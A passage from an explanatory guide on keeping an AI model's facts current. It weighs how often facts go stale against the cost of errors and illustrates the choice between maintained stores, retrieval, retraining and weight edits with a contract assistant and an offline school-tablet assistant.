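With yearly retraining, a post that changes hands every ten years has x = 0.1, so the model is wrong about who holds it 4.8% of the time. A software library with a new release every month has x = 12, so the model is wrong about the current release 92% of the time. Both percentages are too low, because they are calculated as if each update contained the latest news, and new models are often already months out of date.

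The cost of an error determines whether 4.8% is acceptable. Looking something up is worthwhile when

chance that it is out of date × cost of an error > cost of the lookup.

If sending a contract to the wrong person costs $5,000, a 4.8% chance of doing so costs $240 on average, while a lookup costs perhaps a cent. The lookup may not be worth the wait if the same fact is only needed for a pub quiz.

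A developer can then work through the facts that a system needs in this order:

1. If an error would be expensive or hard to reverse, keep the fact in a maintained store and have a program check it immediately before the agent acts.
2. If other saved conclusions depend on the fact, use a maintained store for it even if errors are cheap, and record the links when the agent draws those conclusions.
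3. If the fact changes faster than the developer can retrain, or users need to see a source, use retrieval. Show the date of each page, and remove or label old versions.
4. Leave the remaining broad, slow-changing knowledge to retraining.
5. Edit the weights only for a few facts that can't wait for the next training run and that the model must know without looking anything up. Train on documents that state the consequences, and test those too.

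Different facts in the same product will often need different methods.

### A contract assistant and a school tablet

The firm can choose a method for its contract assistant at the first step. Companies rarely change chief executives, but sending a contract to the wrong person is expensive, and a lawyer may later ask why it was sent to that person. The firm therefore needs a store that records the date of Ben's appointment, the announcement that date came from, and a link from his post to his authority to sign. The rules are few and simple, so checking them takes almost no time.

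The firm can use tests to decide how much to leave to the model. If the assistant chooses the signatory itself and makes no mistakes on 300 realistic contracts, its failure rate could still be 1%. In a firm that sends 2,000 contracts a year, 20 would go to the wrong person. It is safer for a program to copy the signatory from the store into the contract and block any other name. The main remaining risk is that nobody records the next change of chief executive, so the firm should make recording it part of the appointment procedure. Editing the model to prefer Ben would add little, because the program doesn't use the model's belief about who signs.

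Yearly retraining suits a study assistant that runs offline on school tablets. Pupils ask it about history, science, geography and much else, so nobody could list all the facts it needs. Most of those facts change slowly, and a teacher can correct an occasional mistake. The retraining should use text marked with its date and replay older material, so that the assistant can still answer questions about who held an office in the past.

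The tablet can't look up this week's football results or a new prime minister, so its system prompt should give the training cutoff and today's date, and tell the model to warn pupils when an answer may have changed. If a country changes its name just after a training run, the developer could train the model on a set of documents about the new name without waiting a year. A mistake in first-aid instructions could injure someone, so the developer should put them in a small checked file on the tablet and have the program display them word for word.
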